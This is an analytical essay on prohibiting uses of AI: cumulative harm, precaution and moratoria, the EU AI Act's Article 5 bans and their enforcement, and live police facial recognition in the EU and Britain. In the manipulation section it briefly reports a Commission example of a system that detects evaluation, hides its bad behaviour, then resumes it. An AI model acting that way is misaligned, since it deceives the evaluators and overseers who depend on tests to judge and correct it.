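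Licensing can also go wrong even when each decision is reasonable on its own. A customer with a nervous voice can go elsewhere if one insurer uses the software, but if all twenty insurers in a country use it, she may be unable to make a successful claim anywhere. If each licence brings a benefit of 10 and n licences together do harm of n², an agency that assesses each application as if it were the only one will weigh a benefit of 10 against a harm of 1 and approve all twenty. The total benefit is then 200 and the total harm 400. A ban would avoid that loss, but a limit of five licences would do better, with a benefit of 50 and a harm of 25. Cumulative harm therefore justifies a ban only if a limit on numbers is unworkable, perhaps because the agency couldn't fairly decide who gets the licences or couldn't count the users.

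Lawmakers also need to be able to define the forbidden class and police it. How they define the class partly determines how much of it is harmful. "AI that analyses voices" includes dictation software and medical tests, most of them harmless, while "AI that infers from a voice whether a claimant is lying" excludes them. If the definition is too narrow, a company can avoid the ban by relabelling its lie detector as a "stress monitor".

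*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* considers prohibitions together with the means of detecting breaches, and notes where a law has only the prohibition. Some of the experts in the mitigation survey worried that if AI providers prohibited high-stakes applications in their terms of use, customers would evade the prohibition or move to less regulated places. A user can also comply formally but get someone else to do what is forbidden, as some American police officers have done by asking neighbouring forces to run face searches for them.

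All of these criteria share a weakness, which is that the model adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. Insurers and their honest customers might gain more in total than falsely accused claimants lose, but a court could still find that the claimants bear too much of the burden. European courts address this through the proportionality test, under which a benefit to some people doesn't automatically justify restricting the rights of others.

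### Precaution

Often a legislature can't say even roughly how many uses are harmful. The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, is meant for such situations. In the mild version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version only allows governments to act before they have proof. A stronger version would forbid an activity until its supporters prove it is safe.

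In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the strong version of the precautionary principle, which forbids anything that hasn't been proven safe. Regulation has risks too, so the principle would also forbid the ban. If a government keeps a new drug off the market until it is proven safe, patients may die for lack of it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and neglect others. They vividly imagine the harm a new technology might do to them and hardly notice the benefits they would miss without it.

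The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered in 2006 by restricting the principle with conditions taken from John Rawls. In his version, regulators should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and could face an unacceptable outcome under the other options. Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, replied in 2015 that regulators can escape the contradiction by demanding the same strength of evidence for the risks of a ban as for the risks it prevents, and rejecting a ban that fails the same test. Sunstein accepts a form of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators consider the cost.

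These replies defend the principle in fewer cases than its supporters usually have in mind. Gardiner's conditions do not cover the voice lie detector, because its worst outcomes are bad but not catastrophic, and researchers could measure its error rate by testing it on old claims where the truth later came out. The principle fits better where a mistake could kill very many people. Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which treat some risks as categorically intolerable. But civilians lost little of value under those treaties, and they could lose a great deal under a ban on a powerful general-purpose AI model, in which case the ban would not meet Gardiner's second condition.

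### The value of waiting

The Supreme Court asks for long experience with a practice before banning it, while the strong precautionary principle calls for a ban before there is any. A moratorium gives people time to learn more, and in 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why that can justify a delay. A developer who builds on a wild valley cannot restore the wilderness, so waiting a year keeps open the choice between building and preserving it.

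Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the voice software is equally likely to bring a benefit of 6 a year or a loss of 5 a year for ten years. Suppose also that insurers dismiss their fraud investigators when they adopt it, so they cannot reverse the decision. Allowing the software now is worth 5 on average (half of 60 minus half of 50), and a permanent ban is worth 0. If researchers can find out during a one-year moratorium whether the software works, the legislature can then permit it only if it does. The moratorium is therefore worth 27 on average, because there is an even chance of nine years of benefit, totalling 54.

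Most of that advantage exists because insurers can't go back. If they could drop the software after a bad first year, and using it that year revealed the truth, allowing it immediately would be worth 27.5 (half of 60 minus half of 5). A trial that the government can stop would then be slightly better than a moratorium. The advantage also disappears if nobody learns anything during the moratorium. The legislature would face the same gamble a year later, and it would be worth 4.5 because there would be one year less to enjoy the benefits.

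A moratorium should therefore allow research. In this example, researchers could run the software on recorded calls without letting it affect anyone's claim. The study also needs funding, and providers will pay for it only if they expect good results to lift the restriction.

An end date on a moratorium forces legislators to look at the question again, but the moratorium may expire before there is enough evidence to decide, and companies can wait until it does. A condition such as proof of accuracy ties the decision to the evidence, but somebody has to judge whether the proof is good enough. If no product can meet the condition, the moratorium becomes a permanent ban.

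A moratorium makes much less sense when the objection has little to do with missing evidence, for example when a legislature bans emotion recognition at work to limit employers' power.

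## How the EU decided which AI practices to prohibit

The EU's legislators had no agreed criteria for deciding which uses of AI to ban. Article 5 of the AI Act developed over about six years, from a dispute in an expert group to a draft with four bans and then a law with eight. The legislators gave a reason for each ban, but some of these reasons apply equally to practices they left legal, and bargaining had a large influence on the final wording.

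### From "red lines" to Article 5

In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group to advise it on AI. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that two-thirds of the members represented industry, and that members soon said industry pressure had led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. One of the members who said this was the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose proposed red lines had included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The ethics guidelines the group published in 2019 set out seven non-binding principles, such as transparency and human oversight.

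The Commission still considered bans. A leaked draft of its policy paper on AI included a moratorium on facial recognition, but the published version left it out. In April 2021, the Commission proposed an AI Act with four bans: on subliminal manipulation, on exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, on social scoring by public authorities, and on live biometric identification by police, with exceptions. The ban on social scoring revived a red line that had been discarded two years earlier.

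The European Parliament wanted a much longer list. In June 2023 it voted to add bans on scraping face images to build recognition databases, inferring sensitive traits such as religion from biometric data, predicting whether individuals will commit crimes, and recognising emotions in workplaces, schools, policing and border control. It then had to agree a text with the Council, which represents national governments and defended police uses in particular. The compromise of December 2023 kept the ban on scraping but limited the ban on emotion recognition to work and education. It also narrowed the bans on crime prediction and on inferring traits, and preserved the police exceptions for live identification.

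| Practice | In the 2021 draft? | What the ban depends on in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Yes | Distorted decisions that cause significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Yes, for age and disability | Distorted behaviour that causes significant harm |
| Social scoring | Yes, for public authorities | Unfair treatment that results from the score |
| Scraping faces | No | How someone builds a face database |
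| Emotion recognition | No | The setting: work or education |
| Biometric categorisation | No | The trait that the system infers |

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which break each ban into conditions that must all hold for it to apply. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they show in detail where the Commission thinks the limits lie. Each of the six bans in the table applies only if somebody sells or supplies the system in the EU, or uses it there. The other conditions differ from ban to ban.

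### Manipulation and exploitation

The EU prohibits an AI system as manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause significant harm to them or others, or be reasonably likely to.

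The European Commission says the ban covers a wellbeing chatbot that urges users to exercise without rest or water, if some of them can be expected to follow the advice and have heart attacks. The ban applies even if the provider never intended the advice, because the provider failed to take proper precautions. It says the ban does not cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and the users' health improves.

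The stated reason for the ban is that manipulation undermines people's autonomy and treats them as mere tools. But the smoking example fits that reason badly, because people steered by hidden messages lose some autonomy whether or not the result is good for them. The ban actually controls the harm that manipulation does.

The ban is also conditional because precautions count. If a system's manipulative behaviour is incidental, the European Commission considers it lawful as long as the provider has taken suitable measures against likely harm. But the ban can cover behaviour that a system learned in training without anyone intending it. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Such a system may be illegal if significant harm is reasonably likely to follow.

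The ban on exploitation protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies when a system exploits that vulnerability, materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because the vulnerability has already reduced the person's ability to make one. The Commission justifies the ban on the grounds that these people are less able to recognise or resist exploitation, and it recommends precaution where the harm is uncertain but could be serious.

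The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers a lender that uses AI to aim advertisements for predatory loans at desperate people in poor postcodes. It probably would not cover a lender that chose its targets by their brand of phone and how often they travel, even though those details are also related to income. The European Commission treats a postcode as a proxy for poverty when the two are closely correlated, so whether the ban applied would depend on how closely the lender's proxy tracked poverty. Loneliness is not a protected vulnerability, on the grounds that anyone can be lonely. A company that preys on lonely adults can therefore break only the ban on manipulation, under which the regulator has more to prove.

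### Social scoring

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics over a period of time. The Act bans it if the score leads either to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

A life insurer breaks the ban if it obtains irrelevant spending data from a bank and uses AI to set premiums based on that data. But a motor insurer may charge a driver more if a device in the car shows that he speeds, because the data and the decision both concern driving, though the increase must be proportionate to the risk.

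The legislators feared discrimination, the exclusion of whole groups and social control. Credit scoring, fraud detection and staff appraisal can have those effects, but the European Commission accepts all three if they use relevant data for a specific lawful purpose. It requires the company or public body to show that they do. The score need not be the only cause of the bad treatment, so adding an official's own judgement doesn't make a scheme legal if the score still played an important enough part.

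Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned that the draft would leave nobody clearly liable for bad treatment based on a score. They expected vendors to blame their customers, and customers to reply that the score had never fully determined the treatment. The Commission's reading closes much of that gap. It also covers scores that one organisation produces and another uses, following the Court of Justice's reasoning in the SCHUFA case.

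### Faces, feelings and beliefs

The ban on scraping applies to AI tools that create or expand a face recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras. The European Commission gives the example of a company that gathers faces from social media with an automated scraper, converts each one into a mathematical representation and lets users upload a photo to find a match. The example closely resembles the American company Clearview AI. The ban does not cover a developer that scrapes just as many faces to train an image generator if the generator only makes pictures of fictitious people, because nobody can use it to recognise anyone.

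The EU banned untargeted scraping of facial images to build facial recognition databases because such databases take away people's anonymity and create a feeling of mass surveillance. A regulator doesn't need to show that anyone came to harm, so this ban is much easier to apply than the ban on manipulation. But it is narrow, and doesn't cover voice recordings or scraping aimed at one particular suspect. The AI Act itself doesn't stop a company from keeping a database it built before February 2025, provided it stops adding scraped faces.

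The Commission considers that this kind of scraping has no legal basis under EU data-protection law, and European regulators had already fined Clearview tens of millions of euros under that law. The AI Act sets a higher maximum fine and applies to those who sell the scraping tool as well as those who collect the facial images.

The EU prohibits the use of AI at work or in education to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, except for medical or safety reasons. A university may use eye-tracking software in an online exam to check whether a student is looking at forbidden notes, but it breaks the law if the software also reports that the student is anxious. The ban does not cover software that infers an employee's mood from the wording of her emails, because wording is not biometric data.

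The European Commission reads most of these conditions strictly. The ban covers job applicants, and an employer can't avoid it by saying the software is for detecting burnout, since the medical exception doesn't extend to general wellbeing. But the Commission allows employers to use emotion recognition for training staff if the results never reach the personnel department or affect anyone's career. The Act itself contains no such exception. The exception makes sense if the ban is meant to limit employers' power, but much less sense if the objection is that the technology is intrusive or doesn't work.

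Biometric categorisation means sorting people by their physical or behavioural characteristics. It is illegal when a system uses biometric data to sort people individually in order to work out their race, politics, religion or philosophy, trade union membership, or anything about their sex life or sexual orientation. The ban covers software that claims to tell someone's religion from their face or tattoos, but not software that infers it from a cross around their neck, because jewellery is not part of the body.

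Legislators were concerned about discrimination, for instance when a company refuses to serve people because software has classified them as belonging to a certain race. But a company that guesses someone's religion from a cross on a necklace can discriminate too. There is some reason to treat the body differently, since people can choose whether to wear a cross but not what their face looks like, and the cross is evidence of what its wearer believes. Still, the ban depends on how the company made the inference, which may not matter to the person it turned away. Someone turned away because of a necklace would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law and data protection law.

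Police and others may also label or filter biometric datasets that they acquired lawfully. For example, investigators can sort images of child abuse by the marks on an abuser's hands, and a developer can check whether its training images leave out some ethnic groups. Without this exception, the ban would hinder finding and correcting the discrimination it is supposed to prevent.

### Why emotion recognition is banned only at work and in education

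The legislators cited the imbalance of power in workplaces and educational institutions as their reason for limiting the ban on emotion recognition to those settings. An employee or pupil can't easily leave to avoid a camera that reads faces, as a shopper at least in principle can, and has reason to worry about the consequences of a bad reading. In other settings, the law classes emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it, and deployers must tell people that a system is analysing them.

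Power cannot be the whole explanation, because a police officer questioning a suspect, or an official interviewing an asylum seeker, has more power over that person than most employers have over their staff. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint statement by a network of digital-rights groups and its allies, criticises the Act for still allowing emotion recognition in policing and migration. The European Commission confirms this with an example in which police scan the emotions of fans in a football stadium. The scan is legal as a high-risk use. The police break the law only when the system spots possible aggression and starts identifying known hooligans by their faces.

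The legislators' doubts about the science of emotion recognition apply to suspects as well as employees. Police arguably have a better reason than employers to read emotions, because they are trying to prevent violence, but that would matter only if the technology worked. Parliament had voted to ban both uses, so the decision to treat them differently looks more like a compromise with national governments than the result of a principle.

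### Whether the reasons amount to a test

The European Commission wrote that the practices in Article 5 violate fundamental rights and EU values "by their inherent nature", which would mean that no safeguard or good result could make them acceptable. Indiscriminate face scraping comes closest to fitting that description. But manipulation is legal when it does little harm, and the Commission advises that meeting the Act's high-risk requirements can help keep a scoring system from counting as social scoring.

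Live identification by police is even harder to classify as wrong by its nature, because the legislators accepted that a large enough benefit could justify it. In the recitals to the 2024 Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, they called it particularly intrusive but allowed it where it is strictly necessary for a public interest that outweighs the risks.

The other possible general tests also fail to match the EU's list of bans. A test of severe harm would explain the bans on manipulation and exploitation but not the ban on scraping, which applies even without harm. A test of unequal power would explain the ban on reading employees' emotions, but it would also ban reading suspects' emotions, which the Act does not prohibit. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal study of Article 5, divides the bans into absolute and relative ones and finds that the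 article as a whole restricts rather little.

A list of bans doesn't need a single principle behind it, and criminal codes don't have one, but the lack of a test causes practical problems. Regulators who meet a borderline case have no general purpose to consult. The Commission's guidance says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, but that they should interpret "emotions" and "workplace" broadly. It is also hard to decide what to add to the list. Under the Act, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, is meant to develop an objective method for deciding on additions, which the legislators did not have when they wrote the original list.

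### The proportionality test

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets a general test for measures that restrict people's rights. A restriction must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact and be proportionate. Courts usually examine proportionality in four steps. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Finally, its benefits must justify the harm to the right.

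The European Commission gives the example of a supermarket that illegally uses emotion recognition cameras to check whether its cashiers look happy. Good customer service is a legitimate aim. It is doubtful that the cameras are suitable, because cashiers' expressions don't always match their feelings. The cameras almost certainly aren't necessary, since the manager could ask customers what they thought of the service. And constantly monitoring someone's feelings is a serious intrusion for the sake of slightly friendlier checkouts. Better software might get the supermarket past the second step, suitability, but the supermarket would still fail the third, necessity.

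The ban restricts the supermarket's freedom to run its business, so it has to pass the same test, and it probably would. Protecting employees' privacy and dignity is a legitimate aim, and a ban helps to achieve it. Necessity is again the difficult step. The legislators could have allowed the cameras with the employees' consent, but a cashier who fears for her job may not feel free to refuse. They could have relied on the Act's high-risk requirements, such as testing and oversight, but those would mostly make the cameras more accurate, and a camera that could read a cashier's mood would intrude on her more. Letting employers use the cameras only if a trade union agreed would have been a stronger alternative, but unions are weak or absent in many workplaces. The ban's exceptions for medicine and safety also preserve the most valuable uses.

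When the legislators banned emotion recognition at work, they in effect applied the proportionality test once, on behalf of every employer. They left part of the test for social scoring to be applied case by case, because that ban depends partly on whether the treatment was disproportionate. The European Commission gives the example of a town that scores its residents' trustworthiness and takes away benefits from those with low scores, partly for returning library books late. That case is easy, but an authority would have to consider afresh whether a smaller penalty for a worse offence was also illegal. The ban on social scoring is therefore a standard in Kaplow's sense, although it looks like a rule.

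### Do the harm and intent requirements leave anything forbidden?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that the bans on manipulation in the 2021 draft would have little practical effect. The draft covered only systems used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour, and few vendors would admit to that aim. It also required physical or psychological harm to an individual, but they pointed out that harm often builds up without any single event being serious enough to count. They wrote that the Commission's own examples "border on the fantastical": an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for too long, and a talking doll that dares children to do dangerous things.

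The 2024 Act addresses much of this. It covers systems with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a regulator no longer has to prove intent. It also covers financial harm and harm to groups. The recitals published by the Council of the European Union add that harm may accumulate over time. The draft excluded distortions caused by factors outside the system and beyond the provider's control, such as the behaviour of other users. The final recitals keep that exclusion but link it to factors the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

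The final text is narrower in one respect, however. It requires significant harm, while the draft required only harm. The European Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant, but that the effect on each individual must always be material and significant. Suppose a shopping app manipulates a million people into wasting 20 euros a year each. Together they lose 20 million euros a year, but none of them suffers significant harm, so on the Commission's reading the ban would not cover the app.

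The EU's older law on unfair commercial practices could still apply to the app. It has no threshold of significant harm, and an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy. The AI Act therefore forbids less ordinary commercial manipulation than the older law does, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had said of the draft. The Act adds protection mainly where the victim isn't acting as a consumer, for example when a chatbot encourages somebody to harm themselves, and where a regulator wants to stop the sale of a system before anyone uses it.

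They also suggested an alternative to harm thresholds. Canada's privacy law lets companies collect and use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. A similar rule for manipulation would cover the shopping app, because few reasonable people would approve of what it does. But providers would have to guess what a court would find reasonable, and could be fined up to 7% of their turnover if they guessed wrong.

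### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds 500 million euros, so a company with sales of 10 billion euros could pay up to 700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower.

Public bodies may face lighter penalties. According to the European Commission, each member state decides whether and how far authorities can fine its public bodies, and the maximum fine for an EU institution is 1.5 million euros. Yet most of the Commission's examples of illegal social scoring involve tax offices, welfare agencies and municipalities. In a country that exempts public bodies from fines, a regulator could order a town to stop scoring its residents but could not punish it for having done so.

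National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of ordinary products, investigate breaches. The European Data Protection Supervisor investigates breaches by EU institutions. Anyone with reason to suspect a breach can complain. If a case crosses borders, the national authority informs the Commission and the other countries, and the Commission can decide whether the system is illegal, so that a product isn't banned in Spain but legal in France. The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment.

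These powers started later than the bans. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and the rules on fines took effect the same day. So for the first six months, the practices were illegal but no authority was responsible for stopping them. People affected could still ask a national court for an injunction.

The Future of Privacy Forum found no announced action in roughly the first year of Article 5, but older law had already stopped some of the best-known schemes of this kind. The European Commission cites a Polish system for profiling unemployed people, which the government abandoned after it was found unconstitutional, and a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court held unlawful in 2020. A lack of cases under Article 5 therefore makes it hard to tell how much the new bans have added, but it wouldn't prove that the practices go unpunished in Europe.

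### The annual review and the export gap

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of bans needs changing. The Commission can't change the list by itself, so any new ban needs an amendment from Parliament and the Council. The review is supposed to give them evidence before they decide.

On 7 May 2026, negotiators agreed to add bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Council received the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on the need to review the list of prohibited practices, on 20 May, too late to inform that agreement. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, the European Parliament and Council adopted the amendment in July, and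 the new bans were set to take effect on 2 December.

EDRi accepts that these images do serious harm but objects that legislators bypassed the review and put the bans into a law meant to simplify the Act. A review would have allowed proper consultation with the people affected, including sex workers, whose consensual material might disappear if companies filter too much. It is fair to argue for speed on the grounds that the harm was already happening and a slower procedure would have left victims waiting. But the Act already provided for a review every year, and the Commission could have brought that year's forward.

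EDRi's other complaint is that European companies can still develop systems they are banned from selling in the EU and export them elsewhere. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had read the draft as forbidding sales of manipulative systems to oppressive regimes. The Act's text supports EDRi's reading. It defines placing a system on the market as supplying it on the EU market, and it generally does not apply to research and development before that point. A firm in Paris could therefore build software that infers people's religion from their faces and sell it to a government outside Europe, as long as nobody used it or its results in the EU.

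The gap exists because most of the AI Act's bans rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and a rule about what companies may sell in that market doesn't cover what they sell elsewhere. But the legislators' stated reasons apply outside the EU too, since software that violates human dignity in Paris also violates it abroad. EU export controls require licences for some surveillance technology, but authorities can grant them. The EU goes further with equipment that has no practical use except execution or torture, and prohibits its export. A similar rule could cover the AI systems in Article 5 that have no legitimate use, although it would be harder to apply to emotion recognition, which the EU allows in shops and police stations.

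## Live facial recognition in Europe and the exceptions to its ban

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act forbids police to identify people with live facial recognition in public places except in listed cases, which makes it part ban and part permit system. The European Parliament wanted a full ban in June 2023 but gave way in negotiations that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*.

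### What counts as live, public and police use

The ban covers only the use of a system, so a company may still sell one to a police force. The ban applies only when the system identifies people without their active involvement, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. If any of these conditions is missing, the Act treats remote identification as high-risk instead of prohibiting it.

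The Act doesn't say how long a delay has to be before identification stops being live. The European Commission considers a delay long enough at least when the person has probably left the place where the image was taken. An officer who secretly photographs someone and immediately runs the picture through a database may therefore be breaking the ban.

The ban covers publicly accessible spaces even if they are privately owned or charge for entry, so it applies in stadiums, shops and trains. It doesn't cover prisons, online chat rooms or offices that only staff with a badge can enter. In an airport, it covers the common areas but not passport control.

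Whether a use counts as law enforcement depends on its purpose and on who orders it. A transport company that scans passengers on police instructions is subject to the ban. A supermarket that looks for known shoplifters on its own behalf is not, even though the police are not allowed to use live facial recognition to catch a shoplifter. The supermarket still needs a legal basis under data-protection law, and the European Commission cites a Dutch supermarket that had none.

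The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act still covers a system that a company offers to both the police and the security services. An intelligence agency could scan a square for spies without meeting any of the Act's conditions, but police who used the same cameras to look for a robber would have to meet them. The distinction is hard to apply to terrorism, which is both a crime and a threat to national security.

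### The permitted purposes

Police may use live identification when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to look for someone suspected or convicted of one of 16 kinds of crime, if the maximum sentence for it in the country concerned is at least four years. The 16 include murder, rape and terrorism, but also drug trafficking, sabotage and environmental crime.

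The Act allows live identification only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", so a listed crime isn't enough on its own. The European Commission gives the example of a city festival where police compare everyone who enters with a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. Drug trafficking is a listed crime, but the deployment is illegal because the police are only hoping that some wanted people will turn up. It could be legal if they had a photograph of one wanted trafficker and reason to believe he would be there.

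The rule is looser for terrorism. If police have concrete information about a planned attack but don't know who will carry it out, they may search for all known members of the group.

### How police get permission

Each exception applies only in countries that have passed a law allowing it, and the ban is complete in countries with no such law. The law must say which purposes and crimes it covers and who grants permission, and it may be stricter than the AI Act but not looser. Countries must notify the European Commission within 30 days of adopting such a law, and the Commission is to publish these laws online. Because countries choose which exceptions to adopt and set their own maximum sentences, the Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to differ significantly between countries.

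Suppose police in a country with such a law learn that a kidnapper is about to move a child through a railway station, and they want to use live facial recognition to find the child. They must already have assessed how the system affects fundamental rights and registered it in a non-public part of an EU database. They then ask a judge or an independent authority for permission, and must show that the search is necessary, proportionate and limited in area, duration and the people it targets. A prosecutor who supervises the investigation isn't independent enough to decide. If the system reports a match, two trained people must normally confirm it separately before anyone acts on it. Afterwards, the police notify two regulators.

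In an emergency, police may start using live facial recognition without a judge's approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results, but people who walked past will already have been scanned.

Each use of live recognition needs permission, but installing the cameras does not. A city can therefore equip all its stations for live recognition and switch it on only when a judge agrees. Having the cameras in place makes sense for a kidnapping, when there is no time to put them up, but it also removes most of the practical obstacles to using the system for other purposes if a later parliament changes the law.

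A judge can't approve live facial recognition to catch shoplifters or patrol a high street, however good the safeguards, so those uses are banned in the strict sense. For the listed purposes, the law works as a licensing system.

### Identification after the event

Police face lighter rules when they use facial recognition on recorded footage instead of live video. They may search for a suspect in any criminal offence, not only the 16 kinds listed for live use, and the AI Act doesn't require a special national law. They need permission from a judicial or administrative authority, but can request it up to 48 hours after starting. They don't need it for the first identification of a suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the 2026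 amendment postponed them to December 2027, along with the other duties for high-risk systems.

Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) has the subtitle "Much ado about nothing?", and the Act's different treatment of recorded footage is a good reason to question the ban's value. The legislators worried that officers have no time to check a live match, which isn't a problem with recordings. But they also worried that people would feel constantly watched, and that concern applies to recordings too, because someone deciding whether to go to a demonstration has little reason to care whether the police will identify her that afternoon or the following week.

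### The arithmetic of a watchlist

Suppose 50,000 people walk past a police camera in a day and five of them are on the watchlist. If the system detects 80% of wanted people, it finds four and misses one. Even a false-alert rate of 0.1% produces about 50 false alerts among the other 49,995 people, so only four of about 54 alerts are right. If the rate falls to 0.01%, there are about five false alerts, and four of about nine alerts are right.

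False alerts outnumber correct ones in the first case because only one passer-by in 10,000 is on the list. Even a small error rate among the other 9,999 produces more alerts than the one wanted person does.

British police now report much lower rates than either of these. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations and had one false match (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, about one in 300,000.

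| | 0.1% false alerts | 0.01% false alerts | Rail trial's rate (1 in 500,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| False alerts | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 7% | 44% | 98% |
| People scanned who are not on the list | 49,995 | 49,995 | 49,995 |

If these figures are right, the number of false alerts is no longer a strong argument against live recognition. But a stricter threshold for a match means more missed people. Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the station cameras unnoticed, so the published false-alert rates don't show how well the system finds them. The rail trial cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests.

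The last row of the table is the same in every column. Better software protects people from being mistaken for someone else, but the police still have to scan everybody to find the five people they are looking for. Greater accuracy may also strengthen the argument from surveillance, because a government that wants to know who attends a particular mosque or march learns more from an accurate system.

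The EU's requirement of a specific target also reduces errors, because a shorter watchlist creates fewer chances of a false match. If a camera scans 50,000 people a day and a watchlist of 10,000 names produces false alerts for 0.1% of them, a list of one name should produce roughly one ten-thousandth as many, or one false alert every 200 days. The camera still scans 50,000 people a day to find one person, which is why the EU also requires a judge to decide whether finding that person justifies the scanning.

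### Hungary and Italy

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned public assemblies that violate the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, a change aimed at Budapest Pride. People who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros, and police could use facial recognition to identify them. Civil-liberties groups argued that this use of facial recognition broke Article 5.

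They are clearly right if the police identify people live, because attending a banned march is a petty offence, far below the EU's threshold of four years in prison. But Hungarian police send images to a state forensic institute for comparison, so the government could say that the identification happens after the event. Under the European Commission's test, the search would probably be live if the result came back while people were still marching, and would fall outside the ban if it came back a week later, though the marchers would face the same fine in both cases.

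More than 100,000 people joined the march on 28 June 2025, and police announced in July that they would not fine people for taking part. Many people came to defy the ban on it, so the threat of identification may still have deterred others despite the large turnout.

In December 2021 Italy's parliament imposed a moratorium on the use of facial recognition cameras in public places by public authorities and private companies. It was to last until the end of 2023 or until parliament passed a law on the subject, and parliament later extended the deadline to the end of 2025. Police could still use the cameras to fight crime if the data-protection authority approved, so the moratorium was stricter for shops than for police. Article 5, by contrast, restricts police and leaves shops to data-protection law. Since February 2025, Italian police have needed a national law before they can identify people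 live, whether or not the moratorium continues.

### Britain expands without a ban

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 5, and police in England and Wales use live facial recognition widely. London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests directly from its use in the year to September 2025, as the Home Office reported in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. The force then tested cameras mounted on street furniture in the London borough of Croydon for six months. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force planned to put similar cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026. Police in Scotland had not yet used the technology when the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner published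 *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*.

The courts have mainly asked whether police follow clear rules. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in *Bridges* because the force had no clear criteria for whom it put on watchlists or where it used the cameras. The Met wrote a more detailed policy, which the High Court upheld in April 2026. One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, was walking near London Bridge when the system matched him to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and his fellow claimant, the campaigner Silkie Carlo, argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion. They didn't argue that it was disproportionate or that live recognition was unlawful in principle, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026).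 Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants were expected to appeal, according to Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

The Met's policy allows live recognition in three situations. The AI Act would treat them quite differently:

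| What the Met's policy allows | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scanning at crime hotspots and places linked to missing people | Illegal as a general search for wanted people; possible for a particular missing person |
| Protecting major events and critical infrastructure | Possible only against a specific threat |
| Acting on intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be somewhere | Possible for a listed crime, with a national law and independent permission |

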